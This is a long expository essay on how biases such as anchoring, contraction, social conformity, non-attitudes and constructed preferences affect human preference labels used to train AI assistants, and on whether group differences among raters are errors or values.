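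The theory has been applied to preferences as well as tones. In *Time-Order Effects for Aesthetic Preference*, Hellström had people choose which they preferred of two successive colour patterns or two jingles. The second item carried more weight, and people tended to prefer it overall. The model explains this tendency by a reference level below the attractiveness of the average item, and that low level may reflect the plain background. Of all the laboratory work, this is the closest to preference labelling, because people stated a preference between two things and had no correct answer.

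A rival explanation, which needs no remembered standard, is that people simply prefer whatever comes first. Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, found that people more often chose the first of two consumer items that appeared in quick succession. Coming first also helped an option that people would judge negatively, a criminal. A preference for the first option would explain both results. Hellström's model can produce an advantage for the first of two unattractive items, as in the example above, but it would need a different reference level or different weights to produce one for attractive items as well. However, a preference for the first option can't explain why Hellström's participants leaned towards the second.

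Allen Parducci's *range-frequency theory*, from the 1960s, gives the whole set of items a role. A judgement is a compromise between two things: where an item falls between the lowest and highest in the set, and how many of the others it beats. With equal weight on each,

judgement = ½ × (item − lowest)/(highest − lowest) + ½ × (number of items it beats)/(number of other items)

If a reply worth 60 is in a batch with four others worth 20, 70, 80 and 100, it is halfway up the range (0.5) and beats one of the other four (0.25). Averaging these gives a judgement of 0.375, or 3¼ on a scale from 1 to 7. If the other four are instead worth 20, 30, 40 and 100, the worst and best replies are unchanged, so the reply is still halfway up the range, but it now beats three of the four. The judgement rises to 0.625, or 4¾. Wagemans, Damiano and Van Geert (2025) note in *All set!* that such set effects are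 less well known than the influence of context or of the previous item.

### Anchors

Unlike the effects above, anchoring can be caused by a number or suggestion that does not come from an earlier item of the same kind. In the best-known experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They were asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65.

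Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number and adjust too little. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler argued in 1997 that considering whether the answer might be 65 brings to mind facts consistent with 65, which then bias the estimate. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that the first number changes how people use the scale, not their beliefs about the thing itself. In their account, someone who has just estimated a wolf's weight gives a lower figure for a giraffe because 1,000 pounds now seems heavier. People may also take a suggested number as a hint from someone who knows. This can hardly explain the effect of the wheel, which looked random, but it fits many real suggestions well.

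These explanations make different predictions for a labelling page on which an AI has already ticked reply B. Adjustment can explain little here, because there are no values between A and B for a rater to move through. If considering B brings its strengths to mind, raters will read it more generously and choose it more often. If the tick changes how raters use the scale, their marks out of seven could shift without changing which reply they prefer. If raters take the tick as a hint, they will follow it most when they trust the AI and are unsure themselves, and their labels would then improve if the AI is reliable.

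A perception experiment shows that a person's own first answer can act in a similar way. In *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference*, Luu and Stocker (2018) showed people a patch of tilted lines. Participants first said whether the overall tilt was clockwise or anticlockwise of a boundary, then set a pointer to the exact tilt. Their settings were biased away from the boundary, towards the side they had just chosen, and more so when the lines were more jumbled. The bias was about as large in a later experiment where the researchers told people the correct side beforehand, which suggests that people had been treating their own fallible first answers as fact. Each experiment had only about five participants. But Anthropic's early raters also chose the response they preferred and marked how strongly they preferred it. If choosing affects later judgments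 in the same way, those strength ratings may partly reflect a tendency to stay consistent with the choice.

### How a standard becomes shared

Remembered standards create a shared bias when raters acquire the same standard, which can happen without their ever speaking to each other. Standards that varied at random from rater to rater would only add noise. Suppose each rater's standard is the average quality of the last 15 replies, as Morgan and colleagues' estimate for line gaps would suggest, and individual replies vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. Each rater's standard will then typically be about 5 points from the average of the whole pool of replies, since 20 divided by the square root of 15 is 5.2. Giving each rater a different random queue makes these differences independent, so they average out. But all raters draw from the same pool, so if a company replaces its model with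 a warmer one, every rater's idea of ordinary warmth will rise, whatever order they see the replies in.

The second way raters can acquire a standard is from other people. The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif published the classic demonstration in 1935. He asked people in a dark room how far a single point of light had moved. The light was still, but a still light in total darkness appears to wander. People who judged alone each settled into a personal range. In groups of two or three, their estimates converged on a common range, and people who later judged alone kept to it. Since the light never moved, the group's range was purely a convention, but it gave each member something definite to report.

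Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell asked in 1961 how long such a convention lasts as a group's members are replaced. They planted confederates who said the light moved about 15 or 16 inches, whereas people judging alone said about 4. After each round of judgements, they replaced the longest-serving member with a newcomer. Estimates stayed exaggerated for four or five generations of members after the last confederate left, though they shrank over that time.

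Labelling teams have turnover, as the groups in Jacobs and Campbell's experiment did, but they also have entry tests and reviewers, which the experiment left out. If the tests admit only newcomers who already agree with a convention about hedging or warmth, and reviewers correct those who stray from it, the convention might not fade as the moving-light convention did. This is an inference from how the work is organized, since nobody has run the experiment on a labelling team.

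Sherif's critics could say that his participants only changed what they reported, to avoid standing out. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this objection in *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training*. Participants saw dot patterns that ranged from radial, like the spokes of a wheel, to concentric, like ripples. They said which a pattern was closer to, saw what appeared to be the answer of a partner in the next room, then judged a similar pattern again. A program generated the partner's answers. For one group, it set the boundary between radial and concentric at 60 degrees on the experimenters' scale, rather than at the natural boundary of about 45.

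After about an hour and a half, the participants did the task with no partner and no feedback. Their line had moved from 46.5 degrees to 56.2. It barely moved in people who had trained alone or with an unbiased partner. Six weeks later the experimenters retested 17 of the 21 participants, and their line was at 55.8.

Training with a biased partner shifted the point at which people switched from answering "radial" to answering "concentric". It did not change their sensitivity, which the experimenters measured by how sharply answers switched as the pattern changed. This should worry anyone who relies on consistency to pick good raters, because the participants could tell patterns apart as well as before and gave consistent answers when they returned, yet they were all off in the same direction.

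Prior practice gave people only partial protection from a partner's bias. One group practised alone for 1,800 to 3,600 trials, with accurate feedback on each, before meeting a biased partner, and their line still moved by about 5.6 degrees. When people trained alone and saw the supposed answers of an absent adviser, their line moved by 4.9 degrees, half as much as when they trained with a partner present. People changed their answers most when they were initially unsure.

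Zhan and colleagues fitted a model that separates an initial bias toward one answer from a change in how quickly evidence for it builds up, and the change in evidence was the larger part. Since the effect also lasted six weeks, mere politeness is an unlikely explanation. But a participant who had honestly concluded that "concentric" starts at about 56 degrees would also keep to that threshold when alone, so the experiment is stronger evidence for a lasting change of standard than for a change in what people see. Six weeks may also be unusually long. Zhan and colleagues cite earlier work in which other people's influence on ratings of facial attractiveness lasted up to three days and was gone after a week, and attractiveness is closer to what raters judge in a reply.

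### From tones and lights to two pieces of text

The argument from judgements about tones is weaker for preference labels, because a preference label compares two replies. If a rater measures both replies against the same remembered standard, the standard cancels out, just as the rater's overall strictness does. A remembered standard can therefore directly bias marks out of seven, but it can change a comparison only if it affects the two replies unequally or changes what the rater counts as better.

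Contraction acts on the reply that the rater read first, so shuffling the order limits the damage. In the earlier example, a listener with an old memory of 70 compared items of 50 and 55. When the 50 came first, the listener remembered it as 60 and wrongly judged it higher by 5. When the 55 comes first, the listener remembers it as 62.5 and judges it higher by 12.5. Averaged over both orders, the 55 is ahead by 3.75, compared with a true gap of 5. The labels become less informative, but they still favour the better item.

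The same holds for a rater in a hurry who reads only one reply and accepts it if it beats the stored standard. If reply A is worth 70, reply B is worth 60 and the standard is 65, this rater always chooses A, because they accept A if they read it first and reject B if they read that first. If the standard is 80, they reject whichever reply they read and choose the other unread, so A wins half the time. A badly placed standard can therefore make the label uninformative, but it doesn't favor the worse reply as long as the order is random.

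A change in the remembered standard can reverse a preference when raters want a certain amount of a quality. More accuracy is always better, but a reply can be too warm, too long or too cautious. Suppose reply A has a warmth of 40 and reply B has 70, and raters prefer whichever is closer to what they regard as normal. If normal is 50, A wins because it is 10 away and B is 20 away. If months of warm replies have moved normal to 60, the distances swap and B wins. Shuffling the order or adding raters who have read the same material doesn't correct this.

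Parducci's theory suggests another way that recently seen responses could affect a comparison, though this goes beyond what he tested. If raters judge the gap between two responses relative to the range they have recently seen, that range could determine which quality counts for more. Suppose response A is 10 points more accurate than response B, and B is 15 points warmer than A. In a queue where accuracy varies by 50 points and warmth by 100, the accuracy gap is 20% of its range and the warmth gap is 15%, so the rater would prefer A. In a queue where accuracy varies by 100 points and warmth by 50, the gaps are 10% and 30%, so the rater would prefer B.

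The laboratory finding most likely to carry over is that people who judge one item at a time build a standard from recent items and use it without meaning to. This held for lines and vibrations, and earlier items also affected judgements of taste when people judged paintings. It very probably applies to the marks out of seven that OpenAI's raters gave. The case for contraction is weaker, because the tones lasted only a twentieth of a second, whereas two replies usually stay on the screen and a rater can look back. But Raviv and colleagues note that a longer delay or a distracting task between items makes contraction stronger. A rater who reads 240 words a minute spends two and a half minutes on a 600-word second reply, while the memory of the first fades. Contraction should therefore matter most for long replies and tight time limits, if it matters at all.

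The dot patterns make it plausible that reviewers instil in raters a shared idea of proper warmth, which lasts for weeks and carries over from project to project, but this is pure inference. Participants in the dot-pattern study had to place one line on one scale, with no reason to prefer any particular place for it. Raters have long-held opinions about good writing, which may resist a partner's influence better than an arbitrary line does. On the other hand, "helpful" is vague and may leave even more room for influence, as the moving light did.

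An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign raters to two groups, one judging a few hundred comparisons of mostly brisk replies and the other a few hundred of mostly warm ones, with topics and accuracy matched. Both groups would then judge the same test pairs, which differ in warmth and little else. Each pair would appear in both orders, and the first reply would stay on screen for half the pairs and be hidden for the rest. If labels are noisy readings of stable preferences, the groups will choose the warm reply equally often. If the earlier comparisons shift raters' idea of normal warmth, the groups will differ by the same amount in both orders, whether or not the first reply stays visible. Contraction would produce an order effect that shrinks when raters can look back.

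To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between the groups, such as 50% against 55%, the experiment would need about 1,570 independent labels per group, and more if each person labels many pairs. A second stage could follow Zhan and colleagues by adding a simulated reviewer who consistently favours hedged replies, then removing the reviewer and testing raters again the same day and six weeks later. The test should include some pairs in which one reply is plainly wrong. If raters still catch those errors as often as before but choose the hedged reply more often, the reviewer will have changed their standard without impairing their judgement.

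## The view that many labels record no settled preference

The views discussed so far assume that a rater brings either a preference or a sense of what is normal to the comparison, but some researchers doubt this. Raters are asked to choose whether or not they have a preference, and most will answer because that is the job. Psychologists and political scientists have described two ways people can answer without already having a preference. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. A *constructed preference* is one that a person puts together while answering, out of whatever the question brings to mind.

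### Answers from people without an opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that some survey answers are non-attitudes, meaning they have no settled opinion behind them. He used a survey in which the same American voters answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had flipped a coin. Their party loyalties were much steadier.

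People can change their minds in two years, so Converse compared interviews from 1956, 1958 and 1960. If opinions had shifted gradually, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1960 answers less well than the 1958 answers did, but they predicted them equally well. Converse concluded that some people held a fixed opinion while the rest answered as if at random. This explanation fitted the answers almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity, and somewhat less well for the other questions. If a share s of people have a fixed opinion and the rest flip coins, the proportion repeating their answer is s + (1 − s)/2. If 13 in 20 people repeat their answer, then only 30% have a fixed opinion.

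Unreliable questions could produce the same pattern even if everyone had an opinion. Converse responded by picking out people who had raised a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview. They answered the same questions much more consistently, so the questions were reliable for people who had an opinion.

The same ambiguity affects preference labels. In the small study where ten people judged pairs of replies twice, they repeated 68% of their choices. That fits a rater who always has a preference and reports it correctly 80% of the time. It also fits Converse's account if people had a settled preference in 36% of cases and chose at random in the other 64%, because random choices would match half the time (0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68). Asking a third time would not distinguish the two accounts, since all three answers would match 52% of the time under both. Over ten rounds, all ten answers would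 match 11% of the time on the first account and 36% on the second. But nobody asks raters the same question ten times, and raters would remember their earlier answers if someone did.

Raters who have no preference add only random error if they choose at random, but they create a shared bias if they rely on the same cue. Suppose that 36% of raters have a settled preference and divide evenly between two replies, while 60% of the others pick the longer one. The longer reply gets 56% of the votes, and the reward model scores it about 0.26 higher, although no rater had a reason to prefer longer replies.

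### A different preference for each way of asking

The best-known evidence for constructed preferences comes from gambling experiments. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet in each pair was safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. From each pair, the students picked the bet they would rather play, and about an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

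The students picked the safe bet about half the time. Yet 127 of the 173 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had picked the safe bet. Careless slips should be about equally common in both directions, but students picked the safe bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and picked the long shot and priced the safe bet higher in 3.1%. Fourteen other students, who played for real money after long instructions, showed a similar but smaller imbalance, at 32.1% against 4.8%.

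Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is a form of anchoring. Someone naming a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts downwards for the odds, but not far enough. The error is small for a nearly certain $4 but large for an unlikely $16. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and focuses more on the odds.

A person's answers could be stable within each method. One student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed chose a safe bet over a long shot three times out of three, but priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. A retest of either task alone would have made this student look like a reliable rater with a settled preference. Of 11 students interviewed about their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so after hearing how a trader could repeatedly exploit the inconsistency to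 take their points, and two wouldn't change anything. So most had more than a non-attitude, because they had some view about which answer to keep once they saw the conflict.

Economists disliked this result because their theories assume that a person's preferences don't depend on how someone asks about them. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), describes how David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit it with a list of 13 possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Labelling is repetitive, but raters rarely learn that two of their answers conflict.

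Slovic also describes a preference reversal that involves no gambling. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67% preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% favoured the programme that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that people give extra weight to whichever quality seems most important when they choose, partly because it gives them a good reason for their choice.

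If this carries over to AI replies, a rater might choose the more accurate of two replies and yet give the warmer one a higher mark out of seven. Developers who collect both rankings and marks, as OpenAI did in 2022, could check for this. It would be a shared bias, because everyone on a project uses the same form. But Slovic's claim is about choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, so it gives no reason to think that raters construct a preference on the spot when one reply is garbled.

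### Evidence from ratings of AI conversations

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both kinds of answer in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored assistants' replies on a 100-point scale during conversations. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each scored how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Both analyses therefore use scores for single items, not choices between two replies, and the PluriHarms analysis covers only prompts.

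The method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The typical rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms, so a few bad raters can't account for the result. The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile because an appendix reports that 54.9% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent at the same similarity cut-off.

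They then narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to cases where one person had scored exactly the same reply, from the same model and to the same prompt, more than once. They sorted the remaining 44 into four categories.

| Category | Cases | An example | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as the reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
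| Measurement artifact, such as misreading the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unformed preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

The 57% in the first row is a share of the repeats that differed by at least 15 points, not of all labels. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many repeats matched, so readers can't tell from the table how common non-attitudes are. One person can also supply several cases, since three scores for the same greeting make three pairs.

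The categories depend on the researchers' opinion of what a person could care about. They counted all inconsistent ratings of a greeting or thank-you as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain them. But a rater might give the same greeting 100 at one time because nothing is wrong with it, 50 at another because it is ordinary, and 10 at another because it hasn't helped yet. This rater would have a steady opinion of the greeting but no steady way of putting it on a scale. Asking the rater to compare two greetings directly might remove that problem.

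### How much the inconsistency figures show

The 15-point threshold almost guarantees a high rate of apparent inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is about one standard deviation of the gaps between a person's paired scores. If such gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of them exceed one standard deviation, whatever the cause. A rater with completely settled views and a random error of about 10.6 points on each score would look inconsistent that often. The very large gaps are better evidence of unsettled views. Under the same curve, about 5% of gaps would exceed 30 points, but 16.7% did when prompts made the same request in different words.

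Similar prompts can also deserve different scores. Li and colleagues built their prompts by having a language model write 11 versions of each starting request, from harmless to plainly harmful. Only seven pairs in the final set were similar enough for the analysis, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in four of those pairs differed in how harmful they were. In one of the four, a prompt asks how a school records grades and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps. By the definitions in Ghafouri and colleagues' appendix, in at least 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs a rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as they thought a rater should.

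The three pairs that made the same request in different words are the most informative. Two prompts asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and one rater scored them 100 and 0. The average scores were 79.6 and 64.7, so the first wording raised the average by about 15 points. For two prompts asking how to find weaknesses in an app, 22.2% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3 because the differences went in both directions and cancelled out. The wording therefore caused a shared bias in the reactor scores and random error in the app scores, although some raters may have thought the first reactor prompt was worse.

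The claim that inconsistency leans in one direction rests on a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme such as privacy, and divided this by the variation in random batches of the same person's scores. The half of raters with the lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. But this ratio doesn't measure whether a rater gives the same answer to the same question twice. Suppose one rater gives 80 to every prompt about personal data, while another gives 10 to the question about school grades and 90 to a request for someone's home address. The first rater has the lower ratio and the higher average, but the second may have read the prompts more closely. The 13-point gap could therefore reflect a difference between people who judge by topic and people who judge by the details of the request.

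The claim that filtering changes verdicts follows largely from the same gap. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Removing the less consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11%, and removing the more consistent half changed it on 11. The reported 18.6% seems to come from adding the two, which gives 28 prompts. Li and colleagues had also aimed to take 64% of their prompts from the middle of the harm range, where a small difference in severity is enough to change a majority, so the figure would probably be lower for ordinary prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

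### Objections to the no-preference view

Inattention would be a simpler explanation for these results, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies remain among raters who passed attention checks. The results for individual pairs support this. Someone who clicks at random on a 100-point scale will give two scores more than 30 points apart about half the time. Only 5% of raters did so for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, which suggests that at most about a tenth were clicking at random. Random clicking at that rate would explain only about a fifth of the large gaps for the reactor prompts, where 24.2% of raters gave scores that far apart. Skimming is harder to rule out, because a person can skim a harmless question and still get it right.

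Defenders of the standard view can also say that models of raters' errors would account for these effects. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the four categories need different treatment: developers should drop non-attitudes, ask the question differently where people are constructing an answer, repair a confusing task, and keep genuine preferences even when people disagree. Developers can use an error rate to give a label less weight, but they can't tell from it which of these to do. This is a good argument for finding out why labels vary, but sorting cases by hand, as the researchers did, would be slow and would depend on the sorter's opinions.

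The most practical objection is that assistants trained on these labels already work well. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that systematic effects needn't average out. There is little evidence on how much cleaner labels would improve assistants. When Huang and colleagues left apparent ties out of training, their assistants mostly improved only a little. Their method would also miss a pair on which everyone without an opinion had chosen the longer reply.

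### Bias or taste

Even a rater who answers the same way every time may not want what they choose. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the example of a buyer who watches a film clip and then names a price for a bar of chocolate. In one version, someone in the clip spins a wheel, and the buyer offers £1 if it lands on £0.01 and £3 if it lands on £100. In another, someone in the clip eats the chocolate, and the buyer offers £1 if the bar is plain and £3 if it has nuts. A detail of the clip changes the price by £2 in both versions, but most people would call the first change a bias and the second a taste.

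*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't distinguish a person's preferences from their biases. It divides a person into a *reward function*, which is what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them. For example, a rater who always picks the reply that the page has already ticked may want ticked replies and choose perfectly, may want unticked replies and always choose the opposite of what they want, or may want nothing and simply have the habit. All three explanations predict the same labels. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

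Scientists usually break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the three silly ones contain hardly anything else, so they are among the shortest. Simplicity can't rule out reversal either, because reversing both the wants and the planner in any sensible explanation leaves the behaviour the same and barely lengthens the program. The sensible explanation is probably longer than the silly ones, since it has to specify how strongly each bias acts and why, for example, anchoring seems to affect prices for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but don't prove it. The whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could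 invent a language in which the sensible explanation is short.

Nobody seriously thinks that raters want the opposite of what they pick, but ruling this out requires an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call it *normative* because it concerns what counts as acting reasonably. The Bradley–Terry model also contains a normative assumption, since it treats the reply that raters choose more often as the one they value more. This excludes raters who want the opposite of what they pick, but it doesn't exclude raters who want ticked replies.

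Armstrong distinguishes the wheel from the nuts by imagining the buyer as a simple mind with two parts. A modeller works out what matters in the situation and passes it to an assessor, which has also seen the film and returns a price. In the nuts version, the modeller passes on the question and the fact that the bar has nuts. In the wheel version, it passes on only the question, but the wheel still affects the price because the assessor saw it in the film. Armstrong then assumes that anything the modeller leaves out is not part of what the buyer wants, which makes the wheel a bias and the nuts a taste.

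The verdict depends on both the assumption and the facts about the buyer's mind. Armstrong describes a second, inhuman buyer who offers the same prices but whose modeller passes along information about the wheel and leaves out the nuts. The verdict reverses for this buyer, and Armstrong accepts that it should.

A labelling company can't inspect a rater's modeller, but it can ask for reasons, like those OpenAI's contractors now give when they critique replies. A rater who chose B would probably mention its warmth but not the tick beside it. Stated reasons are an imperfect substitute, though, because a rater may credit accuracy when length swayed the choice, and a reader may really enjoy a paragraph's rhythm without being able to say so. Armstrong's rule would wrongly count that enjoyment as a bias if the modeller never registered the rhythm.

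Armstrong takes some hope from how often people agree on whether an influence on a choice is a bias or a preference. *Three anchorings* gives three reasons why a buyer might pay more for one box of chocolates than for another. Nearly everyone calls it a bias if the buyer has just been thinking of a higher number, and a preference if the chocolates taste better. If the only difference is that one seller is rude, Armstrong expects people to disagree, since the seller's manners don't change the chocolate but may be a fair reason to pay less. In labelling, a ticked box on the page resembles the number, and an accurate answer resembles the taste. A liking for hedged replies that raters picked up from their reviewers is closer to the rude seller.

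## Are group conventions errors or values?

When raters who share a background or workplace also share a preference, a developer has to decide whether to correct for it or respect it. Suppose one group of raters dislikes blunt career advice. If the developer treats this as an error and trains against it, people who dislike blunt advice for good reasons get an assistant that ignores their preference. If the raters only picked up the dislike in their own training and the developer treats it as a value, everyone gets a vaguer assistant for no benefit.

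### The case for treating differences as values

*Pluralist alignment* is the view that training should account for differences in people's values. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) contrasts it with the usual assumption in machine learning that each question has one right answer. A pluralist assistant might present several reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective on request, or give each answer about as often as people in the population would.

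The strongest argument for this view is that some raters know things others don't, most clearly in hate-speech labelling. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reviews findings that LGBTQ+ people and young adults are more likely than others to call random social media comments toxic. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) argues that the people a statement targets may have experience that helps them recognize an insult. If only one rater in five recognizes the insult, a majority vote records the comment as harmless. However, in an eight-country comparison that Röttger and colleagues cite, people disagreed strongly about sexually explicit language but agreed everywhere that support for mass murder is very harmful.

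A reward model can have the same effect as a majority vote. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and 60% of raters prefer a secular reply while 40% prefer one that mentions faith. The reward model scores the secular reply higher, and training makes secular replies more common for everybody, including the 40%. If the raters' labels reflect a real difference in what comforts them, collecting more labels won't help, because the 40% don't want the reply that the majority prefers.

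### What datasets show about raters' backgrounds

To test this, researchers need to know who the raters are, which most preference datasets don't record. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries about their backgrounds and what they want from an assistant, then collected 8,011 of their conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers steered some conversations towards values or controversy. Participants saw up to four replies to their opening message and scored each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers hid the slider's numerical value to avoid anchoring, and gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good.

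The models' ranking depended on where participants came from. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among Asians. In the US sample, even the most popular model came top only 45% of the time when people scored replies to an opening message. Chance could explain part of both results. Even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings, and with four replies on the screen, careless scoring alone would push the top model's share down towards 25%.

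Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting different groups choose one model for everyone. The average American was happier with the model chosen by 100 white Americans than with the one chosen by a representative sample of 100, but non-white Americans were less happy with it.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four replies to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers had written or edited three of the replies to differ in values, for instance one leaning towards religious tradition, one towards secular reasoning and one in between. People in every country spread widely across the range. Some of this spread is noise, because each person saw only about seven prompts on each of the two main value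 dimensions. Someone picking at random among the three prepared replies would typically end up about 0.15 from the middle of a scale from 0 to 1.

The 21 language models that the researchers tested varied much less than the participants. Their English replies almost entirely favored secular values and self-expression, and matched the leanings of only 41% of participants. This limits what preference labels can record. If a model writes two secular replies to a bereaved user, a rater who wanted a mention of faith still has to pick one, and the label doesn't record what they wanted. Zhang and colleagues therefore built the Community Alignment dataset by prompting a model to write several replies at once that represented diverse values. The dataset holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. In PRISM, each prompt had only one rater, so nobody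 could separate differences between people from differences between conversations.

### How much group membership explains

Age, sex and politics are usually weak predictors of how someone will rate. In a study by Li and colleagues, 100 raters each scored the same 150 prompts for harm. Ten demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in scores. Allowing for interactions between traits, so that education could matter more for some personalities than others, raised this to 6.9%. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%.

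These percentages understate the role of traits in disagreement, because much of the variance comes from some prompts being worse than others. If prompt features account for 27.3% of the variance, at most 72.7% is disagreement about the same prompt. Traits then explain at least 3% of the disagreement, or 9% with the combinations. Both shares are still small, and they concern harm scores, not choices between replies.

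In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individuals' labels in six datasets, giving it either no information about the rater, demographic details, or examples of the rater's earlier labels. Demographic details made little difference except in a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive. Earlier labels helped in all four of the large datasets. The sample from PRISM, one of the six datasets, was too small for a confident estimate. *Drift* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo predicted PRISM participants' preferences with only about 57% accuracy when given their self-descriptions and stated wishes.

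Raters do share ways of judging, but not along the usual demographic lines. Sorensen and colleagues sorted the raters of a toxicity dataset into only two clusters by how they judged, and the clusters preserved 60% of the predictive information in the raters' earlier labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) also grouped raters by how often they agreed, and its models predicted labels better than models trained on majority votes.

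Ratings on some tasks depend far more on who the rater is. In *iNews* (2025), where people rated how strongly news posts stirred their emotions, the content of the posts explained 13.1% of the variance, and adding information about the raters raised this to 28.6%. Rating replies to someone who is grieving or looking for encouragement may be more like this task than like rating harm, so a developer who finds that rater differences explain little of the variance in one kind of labelling shouldn't assume the same of another.

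All this counts against giving each demographic group its own assistant, but it is compatible with individuals differing in what they value. A group difference that explains only a small share of the variance can still be harmful, because averaging doesn't remove even a slight tendency if most of a company's raters share it.

### When raters answer different questions

Critics of pluralism can accept that groups answer differently and still deny that they want different things. Psychologists call a question *measurement invariant* if people who see the same amount of a quality give the same answer, whatever their group. A rating question fails this test if, for example, two groups both judge a reply's quality to be 60 out of 100, but one converts quality to a rating by 1 + 0.05 × quality and the other by 2 + 0.05 × quality. The first group gives the reply a 4 and the second gives it a 5,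 although they agree about its quality.

Comparing two replies removes this problem, because the extra point applies to both, but it doesn't help when groups understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. For the career question, the first might choose a list of five ideas, the second a warmer reply and the third whichever reply suggests something to do tomorrow. They might still agree about which reply is most informative and which is warmest.

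Test–retest checks wouldn't reveal that raters had understood the question differently. In that case the question needs fixing, whereas if raters want different things, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers may need to personalize the assistant. A pluralist could reply that the two cases are hard to separate, because valuing support may be what leads someone to read "helpful" as "supportive".

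In 2002, Steven Heine and colleagues described another problem, the *reference-group effect*, in which people rate things against their own group's norm. Experts on the cultures agreed that East Asians were more collectivist than North Americans, but questionnaires often didn't show it. One explanation is that a Japanese person asked how much they value group harmony compares themselves with other Japanese people, while a Canadian compares themselves with other Canadians. When the researchers changed the comparison group, the expected differences grew.

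The effect can create a gap between raters or hide one. Suppose ordinary politeness is 70 out of 100 in one country and 50 in another. A reply at 60 seems curt to raters in the first country and polite to raters in the second, even if both groups notice the same courtesies. But if raters in each country see replies in their own country's style, both groups might give an average rating of 6 out of 7 and appear to want the same assistant.

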